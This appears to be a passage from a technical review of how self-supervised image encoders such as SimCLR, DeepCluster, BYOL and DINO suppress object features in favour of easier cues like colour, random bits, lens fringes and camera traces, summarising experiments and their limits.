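As the number of digit images rose, SimCLR's encoders got better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet objects. Changing the batch size or adding layers to the projection head made almost no difference. Part of the improvement on digits would probably happen even without competition, since an encoder trained on only a handful of digit images learns little that helps it recognise new ones. The drop in object accuracy is better evidence of competition, because the photographs stayed the same.

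A supervised network trained on the same images with ImageNet labels lost very little accuracy, so the digits had not hidden the objects. This comparison can't show that SimCLR should have learned the objects, because SimCLR's loss, unlike training with labels, doesn't reward a network for recognising them.

Li and colleagues describe the opposite result on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, in which each image shows a digit on top of a photographed object. Contrastive methods learned the background object but not the digit. The layout probably explains the difference, since a single digit on a large, colourful background is easier to miss than nine copies of it. How easy a feature is to learn therefore depends on how the images present it, as well as on what it is.

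### A large digit beside a small one

MultiDigits removes the difference in content by making both features digits. Chen and colleagues placed two digits at random on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After training, they tested each digit size separately, with a single digit on the canvas.

These are the linear probe accuracies for the small digit, in per cent.

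| Width of the other digit, in pixels | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 | 39.9 |
| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 19.8 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.7 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

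At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's accuracy on the small digit falls from 98.7% to 20.3%, barely better than an untrained network's. Most of the drop comes between widths of 50 and 60 pixels. Accuracy on the other digit never falls below 98.7%. A lower temperature delays the drop but doesn't prevent it.

The larger digit must have caused this, because crowding and random cropping can't explain it. In another test, Chen and colleagues placed up to 16 digits of equal size on the canvas, without overlaps, and SimCLR still reached 98.3%. Cropping is a more plausible explanation than crowding, because a random crop is more likely to miss a small digit than a large one, which makes the small digit less reliable for matching two views. But crops were just as likely to miss the small digit when the other digit was also 20 pixels wide, and SimCLR learned it then.

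### How few random bits are enough

The third collection, RandBit, lets researchers set exactly how much information the planted feature carries. A colour image has three channels, for the red, green and blue values of its pixels. RandBit adds $k$ more channels, each filled at random with either all zeros or all ones. SimCLR alters only the original channels, so both views of an image carry the same $k$ bits.

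Suppose an encoder has to find an image's partner among $N$ candidates. There are $2^k$ possible codes, so the average number of wrong candidates that share the image's code is

$$\frac{N-1}{2^k}.$$

For $N = 1{,}024$, this is how well an encoder can do using the bits alone.

| Random bits, $k$ | Wrong candidates with the same code | Chance that there are none | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 0% | 6.93 |
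| 5 | 32 | almost 0% | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 37% | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that the encoder divides its probability equally among the candidates with the right code and gives the others none. In practice the temperature stops the loss from falling this far, but the pattern is the same. With 15 bits, the code nearly always identifies the partner. Recording the picture as well could lower the loss by only about 0.02, so training puts almost no pressure on the encoder to learn it.

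The experimental results match this arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 planted bits were enough to make encoders ignore the picture completely. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of damage on MNIST and ImageNet. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and the stored comparison images used by MoCo did not prevent it. SimCLR also fails in newer versions of the test, such as the one in *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026), which puts a random patch in the corner of each image.

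Larger batches don't help much because each extra bit halves the number of wrong candidates with the same code, so the batch has to double to keep that number constant. Chen and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on images containing only random bits, using only the part of the loss that spreads representations apart. That part stopped improving after a few bits, and the batch size needed to go further grew exponentially. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most image collections.

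A photograph's colours can easily carry this much information. Eight independent colour measurements, each with four distinguishable levels, have $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible combinations, or 16 bits. Two crops of a photograph never have exactly the same colours, though, so fewer than 16 bits would help to match them.

Xue and colleagues repeated the test with encoders of different sizes. On MNIST, adding bits made suppression worse and enlarging the representation eased it, except with 15 bits, where a larger representation didn't solve the problem. That fits their theorem that suppression can persist however many outputs the encoder has. They also added a single random bit to CIFAR-100, and accuracy on its 100 classes rose from 11.7% to 38.5% as they increased the network's width setting from 4 to 128. Wider networks tend to be better at recognising objects anyway, so less suppression may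 account for only part of the gain.

Chen and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder of the same size on MNIST. This type of network compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. The random bits did it much less harm, probably because knowing the bits doesn't help the network redraw a digit, so an encoder that recorded only the bits would still have a high loss. Reconstruction can preserve a feature that a contrastive loss allows the encoder to drop, but it doesn't make that feature the strongest one in the representation, which matters if the next step is clustering.

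### Encoders with a lower loss

Chen and colleagues mostly varied the planted feature in these experiments. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* describes experiments that keep the images fixed and vary the training instead. Its main test uses Trifeature, a collection of 100,000 computer-drawn images that Hermann and Lampinen (2020) introduced in *What shapes feature representations?* Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. Every combination appears 100 times, with the shape's position and angle varying.

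Robinson and his colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature, varying the temperature and how strongly training favoured comparison images that are hard to tell apart. They left out the usual recolouring so that the encoders could still use colour. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on STL-digits, which prints nine copies of a digit over a photographed object, those with a lower loss tended to be more accurate on digits and less accurate on objects. With the settings that made images easiest to tell apart, the object probe was less accurate after training than before.

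Colour on Trifeature has only ten values, so unlike 15 random bits it can't identify an individual image. In a batch of 512, about 51 other images have the same colour. But at a temperature of 0.5, SimCLR's default in these experiments, colour alone provides about four fifths of the possible reduction in loss. An encoder that gives every image the same representation has a loss of 6.93. One that perfectly separates the ten colours and records nothing else can reach about 5.31, and the best possible encoder with many outputs can reach about 4.95.

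The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. To make the losses comparable, Robinson and colleagues calculated all of them at a temperature of 0.5, whatever temperature they had used in training. This favours encoders trained near 0.5, and higher temperatures also tended to produce encoders that represented colour well. The results show that a low loss is a poor guide to how well an encoder represents objects, but not that reducing a given encoder's loss makes its object features worse. With only seven encoders, about one sample in twenty would show a correlation stronger than 0.75, positive or negative, even if loss and accuracy were unrelated.

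### The same preferences in supervised networks

Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature to study supervised networks, and those networks were also biased towards colour. They first tested untrained networks with random weights. Linear probes decoded colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. In AlexNet, one of the two architectures, they decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer.

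They then trained networks on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, because each colour always appeared with its own shape. After training, probes could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were the two predictors, probes could read shape better. In each case, the feature that was easier to read after training had also been easier to read before it.

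A network can also rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that is more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen tested this with strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that needed a more complex calculation. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

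These results make it unlikely that contrastive losses are the only cause of suppression. They are also relevant to DeepCluster, which takes its first clusters from an untrained encoder. If a probe can easily read colour from that encoder, the first clusters may favour colour. This isn't guaranteed, because k-means follows the features that vary most, and a probe can read a feature accurately even if it varies little.

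The order of preference also varies. Robinson and colleagues found that their contrastive encoders always represented texture better than shape, the reverse of Hermann and Lampinen's result on the same kind of images. Cropping may explain the difference. Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop their training images, whereas SimCLR does. A crop can cut off most of a shape but leave its texture intact, because Hermann and Lampinen designed the textures to be recognisable within a square 10 pixels wide.

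### From planted features to photographs

Experiments with planted features show that deep networks can suppress an object, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs. RandBit's extra channels stay identical however SimCLR alters the image, and nothing in a photograph behaves quite like that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images aren't fully realistic, and say that competing features are very hard to control in large collections of realistic images.

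Planted features are also unusual because they are independent, whereas colour and object are often related in photographs. An encoder that learns colour from photographs therefore learns something about the object too. Hermann and Lampinen found little sign that such a link protects the other feature in supervised networks. They trained networks to recognise one feature and varied how often a second feature matched it. Training generally weakened the second feature or left it unchanged, and the strength of the link made little difference. The second feature became slightly easier to read than in an untrained network only when the two matched 90% of the time.

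A more natural example comes from networks that learn from video by predicting the representation of the next frame from the current one. If each video has its own fixed background pattern, an encoder can copy the pattern, ignore everything that moves and still make perfect predictions. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) points out that this solution satisfies SimCLR's loss and VICReg's, which uses no comparison images. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports that two contrastive methods of this type failed similarly in a study that used both experimental and simulated data. Slow-changing noise can therefore be a problem even in data that researchers did not design to cause it.

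### Tests of clustering methods

Most of this evidence concerns contrastive methods, while DeepCluster and SwAV learn from clusters. Chen and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of BYOL, which uses no comparison images, and found that it also showed suppression on RandBit. They did not test SwAV, but predicted that it would fail because the random bits could produce perfect clusters.

The prediction is reasonable. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that SwAV's objective is a form of k-means in which all clusters must have the same size. Random bits suit that requirement well because every code is equally common. They are also identical in both views, so an encoder that recorded only the bits could predict one view's cluster from the other. As with the contrastive loss, though, this doesn't prove that training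 would find such a solution.

Later tests of other clustering methods suggest the same conclusion. They use Reverse-MNIST, which *Deep Fair Discriminative Clustering* (2021) describes as the 60,000 MNIST training images plus a copy of each with black and white swapped. Inverting an image changes the whole background, and therefore the distance between images, but doesn't change the digit.

*Deep Fair Clustering via Maximizing and Minimizing Mutual Information* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods for sorting these images into ten clusters. K-means on the representations of an autoencoder reached a clustering accuracy of 41.0% for the digits. DEC, which trains an encoder and its cluster centres together, reached 40.7%, and DAC, another deep clustering method, reached 31.4%. The paper's own method reached 88.4%, but it requires labels showing which images are inverted, which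 it uses to keep that information out of the clusters.

We would expect scores below 50% if the methods separated normal from inverted images. If the cluster matched to a digit contains only normal or only inverted images, it can hold at most half of that digit's images, so the total score can't exceed 50%.

Zeng and colleagues also measured balance, which is zero if any cluster contains only one kind of image. All three standard methods scored zero. A zero balance is weak evidence by itself, because the autoencoder with k-means also scored zero on a mixture of two digit collections, where its accuracy was 76.3%. The low accuracy and zero balance together make grouping by inversion likely, but they don't prove that it caused every error.

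The autoencoder's result also limits what can be concluded from the variational autoencoder's good performance on RandBit. Chen and colleagues measured whether a linear probe could identify the digit, while Zeng and colleagues measured whether clusters matched it. As in the example of the cars and birds, a representation can do well with a linear probe and badly with clustering.

None of these tests used SwAV, or the crops and recolouring that modern clustering methods depend on. Assran and colleagues came closer with Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), which, like SwAV, compares views through clusters and encourages the clusters to be equally full. They changed which ImageNet photographs appeared together during training, without planting anything in the photographs themselves. They trained some encoders on batches drawn from 960 classes and others on batches of 1,024 images drawn from only two.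 Each photograph was as likely to appear under one arrangement as under the other.

When each batch contained only two classes, MSN's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by 17.7 percentage points, but its performance on two tests of depth estimation changed by less than two. Sorting such a batch by object would fill only two of the clusters, so training for equal clusters pushes the encoder towards features that divide the images more finely. The ImageNet accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which isn't trained to form equal clusters, changed by only 0.1 points. Clustering can therefore make an encoder lose object features even with ordinary photographs, although Assran and colleagues' results don't show whether colour features replaced them.

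## Experiments on photographs with and without colour

Ordinary photographs already contain colour, so researchers study its influence by removing or scrambling it. They train one encoder on normal images and another on the altered images, then compare how well a classifier can identify objects from each encoder's features. Colour carries some information about objects, so losing it should make recognition slightly worse. If recognition improves, colour was probably interfering with what the encoder learned.

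### DeepCluster on colours and on edges

DeepCluster's standard version first runs every image through a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes around each pixel. The usual filter multiplies the brightness of a pixel and its eight neighbours by each of two grids of numbers, and adds up the results:

$$G_x = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_y = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

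The first grid responds to vertical edges and the second to horizontal ones. If the brightness is 50 to the left of a pixel and 90 to the right, the first grid gives (1 + 2 + 1) × (90 − 50) = 160. Both grids give zero on an evenly coloured surface, so the filtered images of a red door and a blue door differ only at the doors' outlines.

Caron and colleagues also trained DeepCluster on raw colour images. Most filters in the network's first layer captured only colour, whereas the filters trained on Sobel images detected edges. To measure how much each layer recorded about objects, they trained a linear classifier on each of the five convolutional layers. The accuracies on ImageNet follow, in per cent, with other researchers' figures for an untrained network and a supervised one.

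| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCluster, Sobel images | 13.4 | 32.3 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| DeepCluster, raw colour | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Untrained | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained with ImageNet labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

In the first layer, the raw-colour network does 4.6 points better than the Sobel network, which has no colour information. A linear classifier can use colour directly at this layer, and colour helps it recognise classes such as oranges and fire engines.

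In the fifth layer, the raw-colour network does worse by 7.6 points. Most of that gap appears after the third layer, where the two networks are only 1.8 points apart. The last layers are closest to the pseudo-labels, so training pushes them hardest to keep whatever predicts the clusters. If the images within many clusters share a colour, those layers can discard shape information that the third layer still contains. The results fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because the classifiers tested for objects and not for colour. Caron and colleagues found the same pattern on Places, a collection of scene photographs, where the raw-colour network was 4.2 points ahead in the first layer and 3.7 points behind in the fifth.

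The raw-colour network still learned about objects. Even in the fifth layer, its accuracy is more than twice that of an untrained network.

According to a correction from March 2019, Caron and colleagues had averaged their results over ten crops of each test image, while other researchers used only the central crop. The Sobel figures in the table are based on ten crops. With a single crop they are 12.9, 29.2, 38.2, 39.8 and 36.1. The correction gives no single-crop figures for the raw-colour network, which was probably also tested with ten. If it was tested with only one, the fifth-layer gap between it and the Sobel network would be 5.5 points instead of 7.6. The untrained network was tested with single crops, but the number of crops changed the Sobel network's fifth-layer result by only 2.1 points, far less than the 16.5 points that separate the raw-colour network from the untrained one.

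A harder problem is that Sobel filtering also increases local contrast, which could help the network whether or not colour is a shortcut. Two of Caron and colleagues' other results bear on this, and they point in different directions:

- With all of ImageNet's labels, a supervised network reached 57.8% on Sobel images and 59.7% on raw colour. Filtering therefore doesn't make objects easier to recognise in general, which suggests that its benefit to DeepCluster comes from changing what the clusters reward.
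- On Pascal VOC, which has only about 2,500 training images, supervised networks that started from random weights scored 61.9 on Sobel images and 57.0 on raw colour. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects with few false alarms. Here filtering helped although there were no clusters at all.

Some of DeepCluster's 7.6 points may therefore come from contrast or from simpler images. Training DeepCluster on plain greyscale photographs would separate the two effects, because it would remove colour without sharpening the edges. All these scores are for recognising objects and scenes, and the first-layer results suggest that the raw-colour network could do better on a task that depends on colour.

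### How much depends on the first clusters

DeepCluster takes its first clusters from an untrained encoder. To find out how much those clusters matter, Mustapha, Khreich and Masri (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Deep Cluster*, used a measure that they call *initial alignment*:

$$\mathrm{IA}(\theta, k) = \mathrm{NMI}(L; P).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the random weights, $k$ for the number of clusters, $L$ for the true classes and $P$ for the pseudo-labels from the first run of k-means. Calculating the measure requires the true classes, but DeepCluster itself doesn't use them.

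For each of three image collections, Mustapha and his colleagues fixed the number of clusters and chose random starting weights that covered the range of possible alignments. They trained a network from each start and measured its accuracy with a linear probe. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, networks with a higher initial alignment tended to be more accurate after training. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, there was no such relationship.

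Initial alignment on Fashion-MNIST was between 0.37 and 0.41, even with five clusters. Mustapha and colleagues suggest that even the worst start was good enough. On CIFAR-10 it was much lower, between 0.065 and 0.085 with 1,000 clusters. Assigning the 50,000 training images to 1,000 clusters at random would give about 0.02, so the initial clusters contained very little information about objects.

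Another experiment stopped the clustering early and trained on the last set of pseudo-labels from then on. With a full-sized AlexNet on CIFAR-10, stopping after 15 of 100 rounds gave an accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 67.0% when clustering continued to the end, so the early clusters were enough for most of the final accuracy. On SVHN, clustering once worked better than repeating it for 10, 30, 50 or 100 rounds. Repeated clustering can evidently make features worse. We would expect this if the loop sometimes strengthens the wrong features, but the experiment doesn't show which features became dominant.

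Mustapha and colleagues use these results to explain why Sobel filtering helps DeepCluster. They argue that random filters are better at separating shapes than patterns, so the first clusters match the true classes more closely when the images contain mainly edges. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They used the Sobel filter in all their main experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and in none on Fashion-MNIST, so they had no comparison with and without it on the same dataset.

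One of Caron and colleagues' results counts against this explanation. They froze the convolutional layers of untrained networks and trained only the layers above them to classify Pascal VOC images. The networks scored 29.0 with Sobel images and 33.2 with raw colour, so the random filters preserved more useful information when colour was present. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a trained classifier can pick out a weak but useful feature, while k-means groups images by their strongest features. Measuring initial alignment with and without the Sobel filter would be a more direct test and would require no training.

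### Colour fringes that reveal position

Researchers were already removing colour before DeepCluster, partly because of a flaw in camera lenses. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. The second patch came from one of the eight positions around the first. They hoped this task would require the network to recognise objects, since someone who can identify a cat's ear and its face knows roughly how the two fit together.

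They had considered another task, telling real images from images in which one patch came from a different photograph. They rejected it because a network could solve it by comparing colours and lighting. Two patches from one photograph usually have similar colours, so colour generally gives a network little help in predicting their relative position.

A subtler colour cue did help. Lenses focus different wavelengths slightly differently, which in some cameras shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre and leaves thin green and magenta fringes along edges. The network can use the direction and width of these fringes to work out where both patches were in the photograph, and then calculate their relative position without recognising anything in them.

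Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they searched for patches with similar representations and found that some matches had unrelated content but came from the same place in their photographs. To check whether the patches contained information about their position, they trained a network to predict each patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

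They tried two remedies. One replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch with noise. The other removed the difference between green and magenta from every pixel, by multiplying its red, green and blue values by the matrix

$$B = I - \frac{a^\top a}{a a^\top}, \qquad a = (-1, 2, -1).$$

For example, a greenish pixel with values (100, 160, 100) becomes the grey (120, 120, 120). After this conversion, the coordinate network's error on its best images rose to 0.321. This is still lower than the error from guessing, perhaps because of natural clues such as sky at the top of a photograph.

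Pretraining with either remedy improved object detection on Pascal VOC. The networks scored 45.7 and 46.3, compared with 39.8 without pretraining. But Doersch and colleagues reported no score for a network pretrained without a remedy, so these figures don't show how much the fringes hurt performance.

*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) trained a network to work out how nine shuffled tiles of a photograph fitted together, and tested the effect of the colour fringes left by the camera lens. Randomly shifting the colour channels by up to two pixels, which disguises the fringes, raised the detection score from 51.1 to 52.6. Other shortcuts mattered more. The score fell from 52.6 to 47.7 when the tiles had no gaps between them, so that the network could match lines across their borders, and to 43.5 when the tiles' brightness and contrast were not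 equalised.

Smaller studies also found modest effects. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, blurred the colours of their training images but kept the brightness sharp. This raised average accuracy on birds and cars by 0.44 points, but by only 0.04 points once they had added their other improvements. Discarding most of the colour lowered accuracy. Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, turned 30% of images grey in a four-tile version of the jigsaw task and saw only a marginal gain.

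Colour fringes are thus a real shortcut, but leaving them in place does fairly little harm. They are also a different problem from grouping images by colour, because a fringe indicates where a patch was in the photograph but little about the photograph's overall colours.

### Colour in contrastive training

Overall colours are the more misleading clue for a contrastive method, because an encoder can match two crops by their colour histograms. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, reported that encoders trained with a single type of alteration could match views of the same image almost perfectly but still had poor features. Combining cropping with random colour distortion made the views harder to match but greatly improved accuracy at classifying objects.

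The clearest measurements come from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), which introduced BYOL. In this method, a network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another view of the same image. The paper compares BYOL with a reproduction of SimCLR, both trained for 300 epochs with the same type of encoder. These are the linear probe accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent.

| Alterations used to make the views | SimCLR | BYOL |
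|---|---|---|
| Cropping only | 40.3 | 59.4 |
| Cropping and colour changes | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| All the usual alterations except colour changes | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| All the usual alterations | 67.9 | 72.5 |

Adding colour changes to cropping improves SimCLR by 23.9 points. Adding all the other alterations, such as flipping and blurring, without changing colour improves it by only 5.4 points. The benefit therefore depends mostly on changing colour, rather than on making the task harder with any extra alteration.

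"Colour" here includes brightness and contrast as well as hue and saturation. The distortion changes all four, and turns some views grey. Chen and colleagues' histograms combine all three channels, so they reflect how light or dark a photograph is as well as its hues. The experiments don't separate these properties, so part of the shortcut may be brightness.

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the colour distortion. Increasing it from an eighth of the standard strength to the full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered a supervised network's from 77.0% to 75.7%. As with Sobel filtering, disturbing colour slightly harmed a network trained on ImageNet's labels and helped one trained without them, as we would expect if colour is a shortcut for the proxy objective. These differences understate the full effect of colour, because about a fifth of views were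 converted to greyscale at every strength.

BYOL depends less on colour changes than SimCLR, gaining 11.3 points when they are added to cropping. *Bootstrap your own latent* suggests that this is because SimCLR's encoder can stop learning once colour is enough to tell images apart, whereas BYOL's has to predict everything in the other network's output. If that output includes some information about shape, matching colours won't be enough to predict it. This explanation fits the figures, but the two methods differ in other ways, and BYOL still loses 9.1 points when colour changes are removed from the full set of augmentations.

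A second task can reduce the dependence further. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022), removing most of the colour distortion lowered BYOL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points, but by only 0.61 points when the network also had to recognise how far each image had been rotated. Rotating an image doesn't change its colours, so a colour histogram doesn't help with that task. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020), training a second network to find and remove shortcuts automatically did not improve SimCLR's linear probe accuracy.

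Recolouring may also help for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which crops show only one kind of object. In this model, recolouring halves the smallest distance between views of different images in the same class. For example, patches of fur from a brown dog and a black dog can look almost identical after recolouring, so an encoder can more easily give the two dogs similar representations. Under either explanation, accuracy should fall without recolouring, so the accuracy figures alone can't show how much each contributes.

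This 2025 paper illustrates its argument with SimCLR's 2020 results, in which accuracy was 56.3% with both cropping and colour distortion and 18.8% with colour distortion alone. Those results come from ResNet-50, which has 24 million parameters. DINOv3 has almost 300 times as many and is trained with several losses at once, so the older figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current encoder would lose if it were trained without colour distortion.

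## What trained image encoders group by

Object recognition accuracy measures how useful an encoder's features are, but not which feature separates its representations most strongly. Clustering a trained encoder's representations tests this more directly, as long as the images have several correct groupings to compare the clusters with. Ordinary photographs rarely do, because colour and object tend to be correlated.

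### Four correct groupings of the same images

Clevr-4, Vaze and colleagues' set of rendered scenes, avoids that problem because its four properties are independent. Each image shows one to ten objects, all with the same shape, texture and colour. Each property has ten values, so a clustering that ignores colour has a colour accuracy of about 10%.

Vaze and colleagues ran k-means on the frozen representations of ten encoders. These are the clustering accuracies for seven of them, in per cent.

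| Encoder | Trained to | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | match views through clusters | 13.1 | 65.5 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | match views, with comparison images | 13.0 | 77.5 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| DINO | match a teacher's output on another view | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2 | the same, with extra losses and more data | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
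| ResNet-50 | predict ImageNet labels | 13.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | fill in missing pixels | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

Nine of the ten encoders grouped the images by shape and did little better than chance on colour. The masked autoencoder did the reverse. DINO, which grouped by shape, is a vision transformer of the same size trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the difference between the two comes from the training method.

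Recolouring is an obvious explanation, since DINO's training changes the colours of the views, whereas a masked autoencoder has to reproduce colours. In the closest test of this explanation, Vaze and colleagues also trained networks on Clevr-4 itself, using a contrastive loss and some colour labels. The networks grouped images by colour with 84.5% accuracy when trained with light cropping and flipping, but accuracy fell to 26.1% with random colour changes.

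Recolouring can therefore keep colour out of the clusters, even when colour helps predict some of the labels. But this experiment doesn't show that recolouring caused the pattern in the table. Vaze and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would train one DINO encoder on photographs with colour changes and another on photographs without them, then cluster Clevr-4 with each.

Two of the results suggest that recolouring is only part of the explanation. CLIP's training does not use strong colour changes, but it still grouped images by shape, probably because captions usually name objects. iBOT, which combines DINO's approach with predicting the learned features of hidden patches, scored 85.9% on shape and 11.5% on colour. Hiding patches is therefore not enough to produce colour clusters, and predicting raw pixels is a more likely cause.

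### What the clusters leave out

The masked autoencoder's clusters poorly reflect what its representations contain. Vaze and colleagues removed the three directions in which those representations varied most and ran k-means again. Accuracy on shape rose almost sevenfold, to roughly 90%. The representations already contained shape, but they varied more with colour, as in the earlier example where a probe could identify the cars and birds but k-means split them by colour.

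Further training with some labels can also change the grouping. Vaze and colleagues used SimGCD, a method that uses labels for five of a property's ten values and sorts the remaining images into all ten. They trained it starting from two pretrained encoders and from a small network with random weights. These are the accuracies, in per cent.

| Starting point | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
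| Small network (ResNet-18), no pretraining | 58.1 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 67.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 54.1 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 76.5 | 99.9 | 87.4 | 51.3 |

After this training, the masked autoencoder reached 99.7% on shape, compared with 13.5% from clustering its frozen representations. The training changed the encoder's weights, so this result is weaker evidence than the first experiment's that the encoder already represented shape. The small network reached 97.8% without pretraining, so most of what the task requires can be learned from Clevr-4 alone.

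The small network also scored higher than DINOv2 on colour (96.7% against 87.4%) and count (67.6% against 51.3%), although DINOv2 had been pretrained on 142 million images. Vaze and colleagues conclude that the final network inherits the biases of its pretraining. This is convincing for colour, because the masked autoencoder is also a large vision transformer and scored 99.9%, so the type of network can't explain DINOv2's lower score. It is less convincing for count, where both transformers did badly and the small convolutional network may have suited the task better.

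### Why one clustering can't suit every task

Vaze and colleagues argue that no encoder could do well on all four properties with k-means. K-means produces a single grouping, and if that grouping matches shape perfectly, every colour appears equally often in each cluster. It would score 100% on shape and about 10% on each of the other three properties, an average of 32.5%. DINOv2 averaged 33.5%, so it came about as close to a perfect shape grouping as the test can show.

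A clustering that compromised between the properties wouldn't help much. Suppose each cluster stands for one shape, one texture, one colour and one count. Assigning an image to a cluster gets two properties right only if both of the image's values belong to that cluster, and for about half of all images the four values belong to four different clusters. Even the best compromise would average only about 38% accuracy across the four properties, and it would be a poor guide to any single one.

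The paper's title, *No Representation Rules Them All*, overstates its argument, which is about clusterings. A representation can record all four properties, and 10,000 clusters, one for each combination, would preserve them all. But someone would still need labels to know which of those clusters to combine. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket that has labelled its spaghetti and penne and wants to sort its other pasta by shape. Grouping the products by packaging colour would be equally consistent, but wouldn't be what the supermarket wanted.

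Whether a preference for shape is a fault therefore depends on the task. It would help a system that identifies car models but could hinder one that has to recognise a particular red car in another camera's footage. Good results on Clevr-4's shapes also don't guarantee good clusters of photographs. K-means on DINOv2's representations sorted photographs of 200 bird species with 67.6% accuracy, but photographs of 196 car models with only 29.4%.

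### Traces of the camera

Photographs also contain features that nobody would choose to group them by, such as traces of the type of camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) looked for such features in 47 encoders. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, some from views (DINO, DINOv2 and MoCo-v3), and others from captions (including several versions of CLIP).

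They first varied how the image files were processed and trained linear probes to detect the differences. With the best caption-trained encoders, a probe could distinguish six JPEG compression settings with more than 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Encoders trained on views generally retained the least information about processing.

Cameras are harder to test, because people may photograph different subjects with different cameras. Ramos and colleagues collected about 356,000 photographs from Flickr, masked the central 95% of each one, and made sure no photographer appeared in both the training and test images. A probe still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with more than 20% accuracy from every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% from some, compared with 11% for guessing. None of the encoders trained on views passed 30%.

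These traces also affect which images have similar representations. For CLIP, 70.0% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone), compared with 54.1% for DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues didn't mask the images in this comparison, so differences in subject may explain part of the 70%.

Their most controlled test removes that problem. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each photograph to search for the other photograph of the same subject. Every encoder found the match less often when the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%.

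The traces' effect on object recognition depended on how they were distributed across classes. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by its nearest neighbours, after giving images from the wrong classes the same JPEG setting as the test image and images from the right class a different one. Accuracy fell considerably for some encoders, especially caption-trained ones. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy fell only slightly. A trace that an encoder records strongly may therefore have little effect on accuracy unless it is linked to the labels.

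Ramos and colleagues also tested whether altering the training images removes these traces. They trained one type of caption-trained encoder with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. The alterations greatly reduced both the traces of file processing and the effect of those traces on object recognition, but they reduced camera traces less consistently.

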